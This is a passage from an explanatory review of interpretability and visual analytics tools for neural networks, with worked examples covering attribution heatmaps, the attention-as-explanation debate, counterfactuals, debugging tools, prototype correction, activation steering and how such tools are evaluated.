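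The graph also describes the replacement model rather than the original, so, like a surrogate tree, it may not match how the original works. Researchers can test a path by changing its features in the original model. If they replace the Texas features with California features, the answer should change to "Sacramento".

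## How are visualisations used to explain individual predictions?

An attribution graph traces one prediction through a model's internal computation, while most explanations of single predictions score only the parts of the input.

### Computing attribution scores

The simplest score is a gradient. If y is the network's score for a class and xᵢ is a pixel, the attribution is:

sᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ

Suppose an image has only four pixels, x₁ to x₄, and the network computes y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. The gradients of y with respect to the pixels are 2, −1, 0.5 and 0. Dividing them by the largest gives 1, −0.5, 0.25 and 0. On a colour scale from blue through white to red, the first pixel becomes deep red, the second medium blue, the third pale pink and the fourth white. A real network isn't linear, so its gradients differ from image to image, and the program has to compute them for each one.

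For deep networks, maps of pixel gradients are often noisy, as Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) point out in *xAI-CV*, an overview of explanation methods for images. Grad-CAM, a method by Selvaraju and colleagues, usually works on the last convolutional layer instead. Its activation maps are coarser than the image but correspond more closely to whole objects. The program first averages the gradient over all Z positions of each activation map Aₖ, which gives the map a single weight:

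αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In an example with two maps of 2 by 2 cells, the first has 1 and 0 in its top row and 2 and 0 in its bottom row. The gradients at these cells are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, so the map's weight is their mean, 0.5. The second map has 0 and 3 in its top row, 0 and 1 in its bottom row, and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum has 0.5 and −0.6 in its top row and 1 and −0.2 in its bottom row. Setting the negative values to zero leaves colour only in the left half of the image, so the heatmap can't show that the top right corner counted against the class.

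The program finally stretches the small grid over the image. If the grid has 14 by 14 cells and the image 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth outlines in a typical Grad-CAM picture come from this stretching and give no information about the network. Nguyen and colleagues say the method is popular because it works on most convolutional networks without modification, whereas its predecessor, CAM, needed a particular kind of final layer.

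Perturbation methods don't need gradients. They change part of the input and measure the effect:

Δᵢ = y(x) − y(x with part i removed)

Removing each of the four pixels in turn, by setting it to 0, lowers the score by 1.8, 0, 0.25 and 0. The second pixel was blue in the gradient map but is now white, because it was already 0. If the program set it to 1 instead, the score would fall by 1. Neither map is wrong, but a reader needs to know what value the program replaced the pixels with.

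Removing one part of the input at a time also fails when either of two parts is enough to support the prediction. In an invented example, a classifier gives "terrible food, terrible service" a 97% probability of being a negative review. Removing either "terrible" lowers the probability to 95%, but removing both lowers it to 40%. A heatmap of the single deletions would barely colour either word. LIME and SHAP, which La Rosa and colleagues list among the popular perturbation methods, reduce this problem by trying many combinations of changes. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered versions of the input and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. Some of those versions would lack both words, so both would receive some credit.

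*A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) presents SAInT, a program that offers LIME and SHAP explanations for tabular data. The user clicks on a sample in a plot of predictions to open its explanation in a window. In a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, class and sex were the main factors in the predictions for a 19-year-old man in third class and a 17-year-old woman in first class. But the program's global analysis of the same model ranked sex among the less important features. The two analyses measure different things, so they needn't agree, and two explanations are too few to establish what a model generally relies on.

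### Testing a heatmap by removing pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's score for a class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In its basic form, each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (ε + Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ)] Rⱼ

Here a is an activation, w is a weight and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contributed 4, 2 and −1, the inputs receive 8, 4 and −2 (ignoring ε), which still add up to 10.

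Other versions of LRP treat positive and negative contributions separately. One ignores the negative ones, so the same three inputs receive 6.7, 3.3 and 0. Another doubles the positive share and subtracts a negative share, which gives 13.3, 6.7 and −10. The total is 10 in every case, but the third input could appear pale blue, white or deep blue although the network is the same.

Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues (2021), in *A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models*, built VisLRPDesigner because they saw no obvious way to define a best version of the method. The user divides the network's layers into segments, chooses a rule for each and adjusts up to ten parameters. The program shows the heatmap after every segment and can place several configurations side by side.

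In one of their examples, the network mistakes horses for oxen in a photograph of a barn by a lake. With one rule on layers 1 to 10 and another on layers 11 to 38, the heatmaps for "barn" and "ox" made no sense. Moving the boundary to layer 30 produced a clear picture, in which the horses counted towards "ox" and the barn counted against it. This is worrying because the user chose between the configurations by looking for a sensible picture. If a network recognised oxen by the grass around them, its heatmap ought to look wrong, and a user who kept adjusting the rules until the animals were highlighted might never discover that the network relied on the grass.

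Brushing over pixels to remove them provides a partial check. The program sets them to zero, and the network classifies the altered image. Huang and colleagues tried this three times:

- Without the horses, which had positive scores for "ox", the top prediction was "boathouse".
- Without the barn, which had negative scores for "ox", the top predictions were "water buffalo" and "ox".
- Without the pond, the top predictions were "barn" and "worm fence", and "boathouse", which had been second for the original photograph, was gone.

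The first two results match the signs of the scores, and the third suggests that the network used the water to recognise a boathouse.

These tests are rather easy to pass. Any heatmap that roughly marked the animals would have passed the first one, so the result doesn't show that the scores are right pixel by pixel, or that this configuration is better than a similar one. The network may also react to the black patch itself, which is unlike anything in an ordinary photograph. A user could partly control for this by blacking out an equally large area with scores near zero. If the prediction changes just as much, the heatmap has failed.

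The program can also switch off neurons. For a street scene labelled "street sign", the user removed a group of neurons from an early layer with high relevance for that label, and "parking meter" moved into first place. Huang and colleagues report that removing neurons with low relevance had no significant effect, which is the comparison one would want. Eight people, half of them new to LRP, rated the program's functions on a scale from 0 to 9, and nearly all the average ratings were between 8 and 9. (One published average is 9.8, which must be an error.)

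### Following attention through a transformer

Each attention head in a transformer computes one weight for every pair of tokens. BERT is a transformer that developers often adapt to classify sentences, and the version used here has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a sentence pair of 30 tokens, it therefore computes 144 matrices of 900 weights each, or 129,600 weights in total.

DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), in *Attention Flows*, reduce these to a graph. BERT adds a special classification token to the input and bases its answer on that token's final state. The program starts there and works backwards:

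1. In the last layer, it finds the tokens to which the classification token gives a weight above a threshold in at least one head.
2. For each of these, it finds the tokens above the threshold in the layer before.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the first layer.

The classification token is at the centre of the drawing, and each ring around it contains the tokens of one layer, with the earliest layer on the outside. Twelve small cells beside each token represent the heads. Selecting a token highlights everything leading to and from it, and selecting two tokens highlights the routes between them.

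The threshold, which the user can adjust, keeps the graph readable but can mislead. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and a token has one attention weight of 0.3 and seven of 0.1, the graph shows only one link and omits 70% of the attention.

Users can also compare two models with the rings. DeRose and colleagues compared BERT after its general training with a copy trained further on a particular task. Turquoise marks attention found only in the general model, purple marks attention found only in the adapted model, and orange marks attention found in both. One task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question, such as "What percentage of this farmland grows wheat?" When the user selected "more than 50%" in the answer, the adapted model's rings traced its attention to "what" and then to the rest of the question. When the task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing,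 only the adapted model attended to the phrases that set them apart.

DeRose and colleagues had a good reason for using attention here. Both models have attention weights to compare, but the general model has not yet learned the task, so the gradient of its answer would mean little. Their three expert testers and seven online participants mostly thought that the adapted model attended to more relevant details. But there were few examples, and the program does not summarise many sentence pairs to show whether the pattern is general.

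### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

An attention weight is only one factor in a token's importance. A head multiplies each weight by a vector that it computes from the corresponding token, then adds up the results. If each vector is simplified to a single number, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, and a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. A heatmap of the weights would highlight the first token, although the second contributes more. In deeper layers, each token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so attention to "what" may be attention to the whole question.

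Jain and Wallace (2019) ran the best-known experiments against attention as explanation, in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. When they ranked words by attention weight, the ranking generally agreed only weakly with rankings by gradient or by the effect of leaving out each word. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that left the prediction almost the same, and often found them. It is hard to see how the original weights could be the reason for an answer if the network would have given the same answer while attending to quite different words.

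In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero, starting with the highest, until the model's decision changed. Removing high weights tended to affect the decision more than removing low ones. But removing weights in an order based on gradients often changed the decision after fewer removals, so the size of a weight was a noisy predictor of its effect.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that some of the tasks barely need attention, because a network with equal weights on all words did about as well, so shuffling the weights would make little difference on those tasks. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that a network would learn them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to imitate the original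 predictions while attending to different words. They tested the resulting weights in a simpler network that looks at each word on its own. The original weights helped this network, but the alternative ones did not perform well, which suggests that the original weights contain information about which words matter.

Both sides can be right because they set different standards. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that attention can be informative, but explaining why a network gave a particular answer requires more, and Jain and Wallace's results are a good reason not to assume that attention meets this higher standard. The experiments mostly used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so the question remains open for transformers. For image transformers, Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Chefer and others, who found that attention alone can mislead and combined it with gradients.

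In Attention Flows, DeRose and colleagues treat several routes between two tokens as strong evidence that one influenced the other, which is a stronger claim than these experiments support. Their comparison of two models is safer because it shows how the models' attention differs, even if the effect of that difference on the answer is unknown. A user who suspects that a highlighted word decided the answer can test this by deleting the word and running the model again.

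### Which training examples does the input resemble?

A heatmap might show that a bird's neck influenced a classifier's prediction, but not which feature of the neck did. The prediction could depend on the neck's resemblance to those of other birds of the same species, or only on its yellow colour. Showing similar training images helps to distinguish these possibilities.

*Melody* (2020) presents a program that combines the two kinds of explanation. In La Rosa and colleagues' example, the network identifies a blue-winged warbler. The program highlights the most important regions of the photograph and similar regions in photographs of other blue-winged warblers. It also groups the explanations for a whole dataset. An expert who explored these groups found three broad kinds of bird and concluded that the network used colour first and then details such as the head or belly. Some misclassified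 birds shared features with the species the network had assigned them to.

The choice of neighbours depends on whether the program measures similarity by pixels, activations or attribution scores. For the misread 9 in the digit classifier, the nearest images by pixels may all be 9s with the same slant, while the nearest by activations are 4s. Only the second comparison gives information about the network. The expert's conclusion about the order of the network's reasoning seems too strong, since groups of similar explanations don't show which feature the network used first. *Melody* lists as future work a study of whether seeing features and similar samples together makes people more productive.

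### What would have changed the answer?

An applicant who learns that her test scores counted against her still doesn't know how much higher they would have to be. A counterfactual tells her. If d is the distance between the original input x and a changed input x′, the search for one is:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = desired answer

*DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) lets the user take part in this search. It draws the original input and its counterfactuals as lines in parallel coordinates, with a histogram on each axis to show how common the values are. La Rosa and colleagues recount a case in which a classifier predicted that a graduate school would reject a student. The student locked the ratings he couldn't change, and the program found that a better score on the GRE (an admission test) or the TOEFL (a test of English) would improve his chances. He also found minimum values for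 some of the scores.

The locks matter because the closest counterfactual isn't necessarily the easiest to achieve. Suppose the student has 310 points in the GRE and 100 in the TOEFL, and the classifier would accept him with either 318 in the GRE or 106 in the TOEFL (again, the figures are invented). To compare the two changes, the program has to put them on one scale, for instance by dividing each by the typical spread of that score. With spreads of 10 and 5, the distances are 0.8 and 1.2, so the GRE counterfactual is closer. But the student may find it much easier to improve his English. Seeing several counterfactuals at once lets him choose between them.

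*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that DECE can explore counterfactuals beyond the available data. This makes DECE more flexible, but it could produce a combination of grades and scores that hardly any real student has, for which the classifier is least reliable. The histograms help only partly, because two common values can still form a rare combination. The counterfactual also describes the classifier, whose decisions may differ from the school's.

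DECE can also search for counterfactuals for a whole subgroup. If most rejected applicants with high grades would need the same small change in one score to be accepted, the model probably has a sharp boundary there. A single heatmap would not reveal this, because it only shows which features mattered for one input.

Text is harder to change by small amounts, so *RECAST* (2020) lets users replace words. The user types a comment, and a BERT model estimates the probability that it is toxic, shown as a number from 0 to 100 beside a coloured ring. The program highlights the words that received the most attention. Pointing at a highlighted word shows alternatives and the score each would produce. In the example, replacing "idiotic" with "nonsensical" lowers the score. The highlight alone would have shown the user which word to reconsider, but not whether a milder insult would lower the score enough.

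Such a replacement is a counterfactual in the strict sense only if it changes the decision. If a website blocks comments that score above 50, lowering a score from 92 to 70 doesn't change the decision, though the user still learns something about the model. The doubts about attention also apply to the highlights, but not to the previews, because the program computes each score by running the model on the changed text.

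*RECAST* (2021), a later paper on the tool, stresses that the program explains the detector and not "real" toxicity. A user can lower the score by making a comment kinder or by using an insult that the model doesn't detect, and the ring looks the same in both cases.

### When the output is a text

All the methods so far explain one score, such as the score for "ox". A language model's answer consists of many predictions, each of which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written:

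log p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

With a prompt of 200 tokens and an answer of 100, attributing each answer token to all the tokens before it produces 24,950 scores. A matrix can hold them, but few people could read it. A program can instead let the user click on an answer token and tint the earlier text by its scores, giving an ordinary heatmap. The heatmap depends heavily on which token the user selects, since a word such as "the" may depend mostly on grammar.

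Alternatively, a program can add up the scores for the whole answer. This works mathematically because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. But a prompt word that made one sentence more likely and another less likely may get a score near zero. Adding up the scores for one sentence of the answer seems a better compromise, at least if each sentence makes a single claim.

The effect of removing words from the prompt is hard to measure because the model will usually write a different answer. One solution is to measure how much less likely the original answer has become, but this also penalises changes of wording that don't affect the meaning. The other is to generate new answers and compare their claims. Many programs choose tokens partly at random, so the user needs several answers to the unchanged prompt to know how much variation is normal. Changing the prompt may be the only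 option if a company doesn't give outsiders access to a model's activations or gradients. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) likewise describes methods that try alternative inputs as particularly suitable for closed models.

### Images and text together

For a multimodal model, which handles several kinds of data such as images and text, a visualisation can show how much each kind contributed to a prediction. La Rosa and colleagues found only two systems among their 67 that did this for feature attribution. One shows the contributions side by side, and the other uses swarm plots, both for single inputs and for whole datasets. The comparison depends on whether one sums or averages the scores. If an image has 576 patches with a score of 0.001 each and a question has 20 words with a score of 0.02 each, the image has the larger total (0.576 against 0.4),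 but the average score of a word is 20 times that of a patch.

Some multimodal models can also point at things in an image. *Spatial Action Review* (Mohinta and Cardona, 2026) gives a reason for caution about treating these points as explanations of the model's answers. The study used a version of Qwen3-VL adapted to electron microscopy. For each image region, the model answered a multiple-choice question about mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. In a separate request, it placed a point on every mitochondrion it detected. A later program might use those points, for example to outline the mitochondria, while a scientist reads only the answer.

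The dashboard compares the answer and the points with human annotations. The points pass if they hit at least half of the annotated mitochondria, a threshold the user can change. A correct answer with failed points counts as a "silent failure". A grid shows how often this happens for each question type and dataset, and the user can open a single region to see the points on the image. The user then records whether to accept the points, pass the case to an expert, apply a stricter threshold or revise the model.

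Across 541 regions, the points failed for 54.4% of the correct answers, and silent failures made up 27.4% of all cases. The points therefore passed for about 46% of the correct answers and, given the reported gap of 5.8 percentage points, about 40% of the wrong ones. The interval for that gap included zero, so the scientist could infer almost nothing about the points from a correct answer. Mohinta and Cardona found a similarly weak connection for five other versions of the model on 753 regions.

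The two outputs don't always contradict each other when only one is right. To answer whether a region contains any mitochondria, the model only has to detect one, but to pass the point test in a region with six, its points have to land on three. The dashboard doesn't compute attributions, so it can't show which parts of the image led to the answer. It does show that the points are a second prediction, which can be wrong independently of the first. The same may be true of a model's written justification for its answer, because that is also generated text, and its accuracy needs a separate test.

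## How are visualisations used to diagnose, correct and steer a network?

The dashboard for electron microscopy can show a scientist that a model's points are wrong, but to get better points, the scientist still has to find the cause and change something. Suppose again that the digit classifier reads 40 out of 1,000 handwritten 9s as 4s. The cause could be wrong labels or too few open-loop 9s in the training data, or too few hidden neurons. Each cause needs a different fix, so an engineer who immediately tries a bigger network may waste a training run.

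How far a program can help depends partly on what the user can do with it. The three levels of interaction that La Rosa and colleagues record would work like this for the misread 9s:

- *Passive observation*: the user browses the 40 images and filters them, for instance by slant.
- *Interactive input observation*: the user closes the gap in a 9 with a few dark pixels and sees whether the prediction changes.
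- *Interactive model observation*: the user switches off a hidden neuron. If most of the 40 images then get the right label, that neuron contributes to the error.

The last level covers both experiments that leave the network unchanged, such as switching off a neuron for one run, and corrections that change it. La Rosa and colleagues place ProtoSteer, a program that retrains the model, at this level.

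### Tracing one bad translation

Seq2Seq-Vis helps people find errors in models that turn one sequence into another, such as translation models. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Seq-Vis*, follow a German sentence that means "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets." The model's version ended with "when it gets to the streets", so it had dropped the word "dunkel" (dark). Translation takes five stages, and the user checks each in turn:

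1. *Encoding* turns each German word into a list of numbers that also reflects its context. The program shows the 20 most similar states from the training data. For "dunkel", most came from similar uses of the word, so the encoder seemed to work.
2. *Decoding* does the same for the English words written so far. The states at "gets" and "streets" resembled training states that lead to "dark", "darker" or "darkness", so this stage seemed fine too.
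3. *Attention* links the next English word to the relevant German ones. The line from "gets" to "dunkel" was thick, as it should be.
4. *Prediction* gives every possible next word a probability. "To" was slightly ahead of "dark".
5. *Search* builds whole sentences from these probabilities. The program draws the search as a tree, and no branch contained "dark".

A word that ranks second at one step can still lead to the highest-scoring translation, because a translation's score is the sum of the log probabilities of all its words. Suppose "to" has a probability of 0.41 and "dark" 0.40, and the best way to finish the sentence has a probability of 0.3 after "to" and 0.5 after "dark". The whole continuation then has a probability of 0.123 with "to" and 0.2 with "dark". To save time, the model uses beam search, which keeps only the K best partial translations at each step. If K is 1, it drops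 "dark" before scoring the rest of the sentence.

Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the search was too narrow. When the user clicks on "dark" to force it into the sentence, the model produces the correct translation. The diagnosis also requires the correct sentence to have the higher total score, which they say it does. If it did not, a wider search would still return the wrong sentence, and the fault would lie in the prediction stage. Running the model again with a larger K would be the most direct test.

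The click repairs only this sentence. Strobelt and colleagues suggest adding the case to a list of bugs and considering a general fix later. The obvious candidate for that fix is a larger K, but it would slow down every translation and might change some that were already right.

### Grouping errors in a graph network

One sentence can't show how often a model makes a mistake. GNNLens, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *GNNLens*, built for graph neural networks, starts with all of a model's errors. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. A common type computes a node's new representation from its own and its neighbours':

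xᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ W xⱼ / √(deg(i) · deg(j)))

The sum runs over node i and its neighbours, W contains the weights, and deg is the number of connections a node has. A wrong prediction may therefore come from the node's own features, its neighbours or both. To separate these influences, Jin and colleagues train two more models with the same settings, one on only the graph and one on only the features. If the graph-only model makes the same mistake and the features-only model doesn't, the neighbours are the more likely cause.

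The program first shows all nodes as ribbons running between several axes, much like a Sankey diagram. The axes might represent whether the prediction was correct, the true class, and whether the nearest training nodes mostly belong to that class. Clicking on a ribbon selects its nodes, which then appear in four scatter plots that group them by different properties. In the plot that compares the three models, the distance between two nodes a and b is:

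D² = [true classes differ] + (number of models that give a and b different labels) + (difference in confidence)²

The program merges nodes into a cluster only if their distance is at most 0.5. Nodes that differ in even one label are at least 1 apart, so each cluster in this plot contains nodes with the same true class and the same three predictions. This is a sensible way to define a type of error, but it will produce many small clusters if there are many classes.

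An expert used GNNLens to examine a network of 7,650 Amazon products, 677 of which the model had misclassified. The class with the highest share of errors had few training examples, but so did another class that the model handled well, so a shortage of examples couldn't fully explain the errors. The products' neighbours seemed a more likely explanation. The nearest training products mostly belonged to the same class for 355 of the 369 products in the class the model handled well, but for only 67 of the 331 in the class with the most errors proportionally.

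The expert proposed giving errors on the difficult class more weight in training, but Jin and colleagues don't report testing this. The features-only model classified all the training products of that class correctly and all the test products wrongly, which suggests that it memorised the training products. Extra weight may not work, because it could encourage the main model to do the same.

In another case, the fault was in the data. A developer examined a model that sorts 2,810 scientific papers by topic and selected errors in which a paper's features pointed to one class and its neighbours to another. One of these papers contained the words "markov", "model" and "chain" but was labelled "Neural Networks". After reading it, the developer decided it belonged under "Probabilistic Methods", as the model had predicted. The paper compares Boltzmann chains with hidden Markov models, so either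 label is defensible, and retraining the model to match the given label would have been a mistake.

Jin and colleagues also interviewed 12 experts who hadn't helped write the paper. The experts watched a demonstration of GNNLens, followed the same steps themselves and rated it from 1 to 5. They gave it 4.50 for providing an overview, 4.25 for identifying patterns of errors and 3.92 for analysing their causes. The lower score for causes makes sense, since users can see a pattern on the screen but have to infer its cause. Ease of learning and use scored lowest, at 3.67. The experts also wanted recommendations on how to improve the model after finding a pattern, which GNNLens doesn't offer.

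### From a fault to the network's design

*Visual, Interactive Deep Model Debugging* (Spinner, 2024) presents explAIner, which treats understanding, diagnosis and refinement as parts of one process. For the digit classifier, a developer might start with heatmaps of correct predictions to understand which strokes matter. The heatmap of a misread 9 might then highlight a gap in its loop. To refine the model, the developer could add more 9s with open loops to the training data and retrain it. The process then repeats, because the new model also needs explaining.

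Spinner notes that explanation methods often expose a fault without linking it to a cause in the network's architecture, so developers have to guess. This problem led to a later program, iNNspector. In the *iNNspector* paper, Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) define debugging as identifying and fixing errors in a model's architecture, behaviour or training data. They argue that general tools such as TensorBoard work with many models but don't analyse them in enough depth, while specialised visual analytics systems do but are hard to transfer to other models.

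iNNspector tries to combine the two by recording the data from a series of experiments and displaying it at several levels. At the top, a graph shows how each model developed from earlier ones and what changed. The user can open a model to see its layers, then individual neurons, and apply tools that plot the recorded data at any of these levels. The developer doesn't have to train a model again just because nobody had thought to save its activations.

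Suppose a digit classifier gets worse between its second and third versions. The graph might show that the developer had reduced the hidden layer from 30 neurons to 15, and histograms might show that most of the remaining neurons are active for every digit. This would link the fault to the design. If the developer had also changed the learning rate, the graph would list both changes, but separating their effects would take another training run with only one of them.

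Spinner and colleagues based the program's design on interviews with developers about their needs. They evaluated it through three use cases and a study with deep-learning developers and data analysts, and concluded that it was effective and usable.

### Comparing models before choosing one

Developers often choose the model with the best accuracy or the lowest loss. Spinner and colleagues object that such figures condense a great deal of information and don't explain how a model works. They can also tie. Suppose two digit classifiers each get 9,500 of 10,000 test images right:

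| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,300 | 200 |
| A wrong | 200 | 300 |

Suppose two digit classifiers, A and B, each misread 200 images, with no image in common. A useful program would show those 400 images first, because the choice between the classifiers depends only on them. If A's errors are spread across all digits and B's are nearly all 7s read as 1s, B would be a poor choice for reading amounts on cheques.

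Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. La Rosa and colleagues describe systems that compare models by their attribution scores or learned features. A classifier that recognises oxen by the surrounding grass might match a better one on every test image, then fail on photographs taken in a barn. Comparing the two models' heatmaps might reveal this problem even if the test set included no barn photographs to make their predictions differ.

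### Correcting a model through its prototypes

*ProtoSteer* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lets people correct a sequence model without programming. It suits experts such as doctors, who may know which sequences of events matter but have little background in machine learning. La Rosa and colleagues note that such a tool is unusual, because steering tools are mostly for people who design networks.

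The underlying model's prototypes are a small set of sequences from the training data. An encoder turns a new sequence into a list of numbers, and the model computes its similarity aᵢ to each prototype on a scale from 0 to 1. Each prototype i has a weight Wᵢⱼ for each class j, and the score of a class is:

zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢWᵢⱼ

Suppose a restaurant review has a similarity of 0.9 to the prototype "the food was cold" and 0.2 to the prototype "great service". The first prototype has a weight of 3 for the negative class, the second has a weight of 2 for the positive class, and the other weights are zero. The negative score is then 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the positive score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which the model converts into a 91% probability that the review is negative. The user can see which stored examples produced the answer, but the similarities still come from a neural network that is hard to interpret.

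The program lists the prototypes as rows of boxes, with one box for each word or event. A bar beside each row shows how the model classifies the sequences closest to that prototype, with a pattern marking the errors. Sorting by accuracy makes the weakest prototypes easy to find, and sorting by similarity puts near-duplicates next to each other. The user can delete a duplicate, remove an irrelevant event from a prototype, or search the training data for a sequence to add.

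After these edits, the program fine-tunes the model by continuing training from the existing weights with the new set of prototypes. It then shows how the group of sequences closest to each prototype has changed, which is more useful to a doctor than a comparison of the weights. This check includes prototypes that the user didn't edit, because if fine-tuning changes the encoder, any sequence may move closer to a different prototype. The program also keeps earlier versions so that the user can undo an edit.

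Prototypes are still used for new kinds of model. For example, *ProtoTS* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) arranges them in a hierarchy to explain time series forecasts.

La Rosa and colleagues also describe steering through attribution scores. The user indicates which parts of the input should have mattered, and the program updates the weights to bring the model's scores closer to that. One way to do this is to add a penalty to the loss:

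C = C_prediction + λ Σᵢ (sᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the model's score for part i of the input, tᵢ is the score the user wants, and λ sets how much the difference counts. The model may learn to produce the desired heatmaps for the corrected cases while its other predictions stay the same or get worse.

### When a correction does harm

Suppose the engineer gives the misread 9s extra weight and retrains the digit classifier. The number of 9s read as 4s falls from 40 to 15, so a display of 9s alone would make the retraining look successful. But the network may now classify too many digits as 9s. If the number of 4s read as 9s rises from 25 to 60, the total for these two kinds of mistake rises from 65 to 75.

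Overall accuracy can hide the errors that a correction introduces. If a correction fixes the classification of 150 of 10,000 test images but causes 110 others to be misclassified, accuracy still rises by 0.4 percentage points. A program should therefore count the two groups separately, break both counts down by class, and let the user open the newly misclassified images. The engineer should not have used any of the test images to design the correction, because a network can memorise the cases it was corrected on.

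Some of the 110 broken cases may have nothing to do with the correction. Training involves random choices, so two runs with identical settings usually disagree on some images. The engineer can estimate how many cases would have broken anyway by training the network again without the correction. If about 100 predictions still go from right to wrong, the correction has probably done little harm.

This kind of check would suit the proposal to give the difficult class of Amazon products more weight. The change might correct the predictions for some of those products but cause the model to misclassify products from other classes that it now gets right. The ribbons in GNNLens could show both groups if the program had one axis for the old predictions and another for the new ones.

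### Steering language models

Retraining a large language model after every correction would be expensive. Many recent methods therefore work as ConceptViz does when it strengthens a feature, by adding a vector to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v points towards the desired behaviour, and α sets the strength. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) computes v by taking an attention head's average activations over positive samples and subtracting its average over negative samples. It also uses these averages as prototypes to select heads, steering those whose activations can be classified accurately by which average they resemble more. This improved results by 23.4% on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, and by 25.9% on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story. Other methods achieved only marginal improvements.

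*Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses prototypes at run time, in a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. It steers the same layer and keeps the steering strength α at 1.0 for every dataset and type of prompt. This makes it easier to compare ways of constructing v, but someone steering a model in practice would want results at other strengths.

*MidSteer* (2026) reports such results for a baseline method that steers a generative model from horses to motorcycles. The table gives scores for how strongly a concept appears in the output:

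| Strength | Motorcycle score, horse prompts | Motorcycle score, motorcycle prompts | Cow score, cow prompts | Legislator score, legislator prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| 2.5 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| 4.0 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 8.5 |

Someone who looked only at horse prompts would choose a strength of 2.5, which gives the highest motorcycle score. But the increase in strength that adds the last 0.3 points to that score also lowers the score by 2.4 points on prompts that were already about motorcycles. At a strength of 4.0, the horse score on those prompts has risen from 1.3 to 4.6, so the method is putting horses into outputs about motorcycles. These problems don't appear on the legislator prompts. A steering program should therefore plot the effect over a range of strengths and include prompts about closely related concepts.

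Someone who reads only a few sample texts, as in ConceptViz, could easily miss such side effects. Spinner's generAItor works on a language model's output rather than its activations. It draws the model's beam search as a tree, so the user can see alternative outputs and choose a different branch. Choosing a branch changes only the text on the screen, like the click on "dark" in Seq2Seq-Vis. The program can also adapt the model itself, in which case the user needs to check other texts as well.

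## What evidence is there that these visualisations help their users?

Most of the programs described so far come with examples chosen by their makers, favourable ratings from a few people, or both. Finding out whether a visualisation helps involves three separate questions. Suppose a digit classifier reads a 9 as a 4, and an engineer looks at a heatmap that colours the gap in the 9's loop red. The first question is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that the gap influenced the network's answer. The second is whether the engineer reads the heatmap correctly, and doesn't think, for example, that red pixels counted against the 4. The third is whether she then fixes the classifier sooner, or predicts its mistakes more often, than she would have without the heatmap.

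A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. The engineer might read an unfaithful map correctly and look for the fault in the wrong place. She might also read a faithful map correctly and learn nothing she couldn't already see in the image.

### How developers evaluate their systems

La Rosa and colleagues recorded how the makers of their 67 systems evaluated them:

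| Design | Papers | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage scenario, in which the makers work through an example themselves | 31 | The program can lead to a plausible finding | Whether anyone else would reach it |
| Case study with experts | 24 | Experts can discover something with the program | Whether they would have discovered it anyway |
| Case study with feedback | 11 | The same, and what the experts liked or missed | The same |
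| User study with feedback, in which people think aloud during a task | 16 | Where people get stuck or misread a view | How much better they do than with another tool |
| Quantitative user study | 5 | Ratings, times or error rates | What the graphics contributed, unless there is a suitable comparison |

Some papers used several designs, so the counts add up to more than 67. A usage scenario was the only evaluation in 24 papers (36%).

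Even the five quantitative studies don't necessarily measure performance, because La Rosa and colleagues count any questionnaire with numerical results as quantitative. They seem to apply this definition rather loosely, since they include the small ratings study of VisLRPDesigner but not the similar study of GNNLens. All five studies concern feature attribution or learned features.

La Rosa and colleagues consider this pattern normal for visual analytics but recommend involving users more. They also point out that these evaluations would suit any visual analytics system and don't examine the quality of the explanations. They suggest benchmarks with fixed data and tasks. The problem extends beyond their sample. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of 146 papers, cites several studies which found that most work on explainable AI relies on researchers'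 intuition about what makes an explanation good.

### Does the explanation depend on the network?

An edge detector is a simple program that marks the outlines in a photograph. It uses no information from a neural network, but its output can look very much like a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced a network most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to show that people can't judge by eye whether a heatmap is faithful to the network, and they proposed two tests instead.

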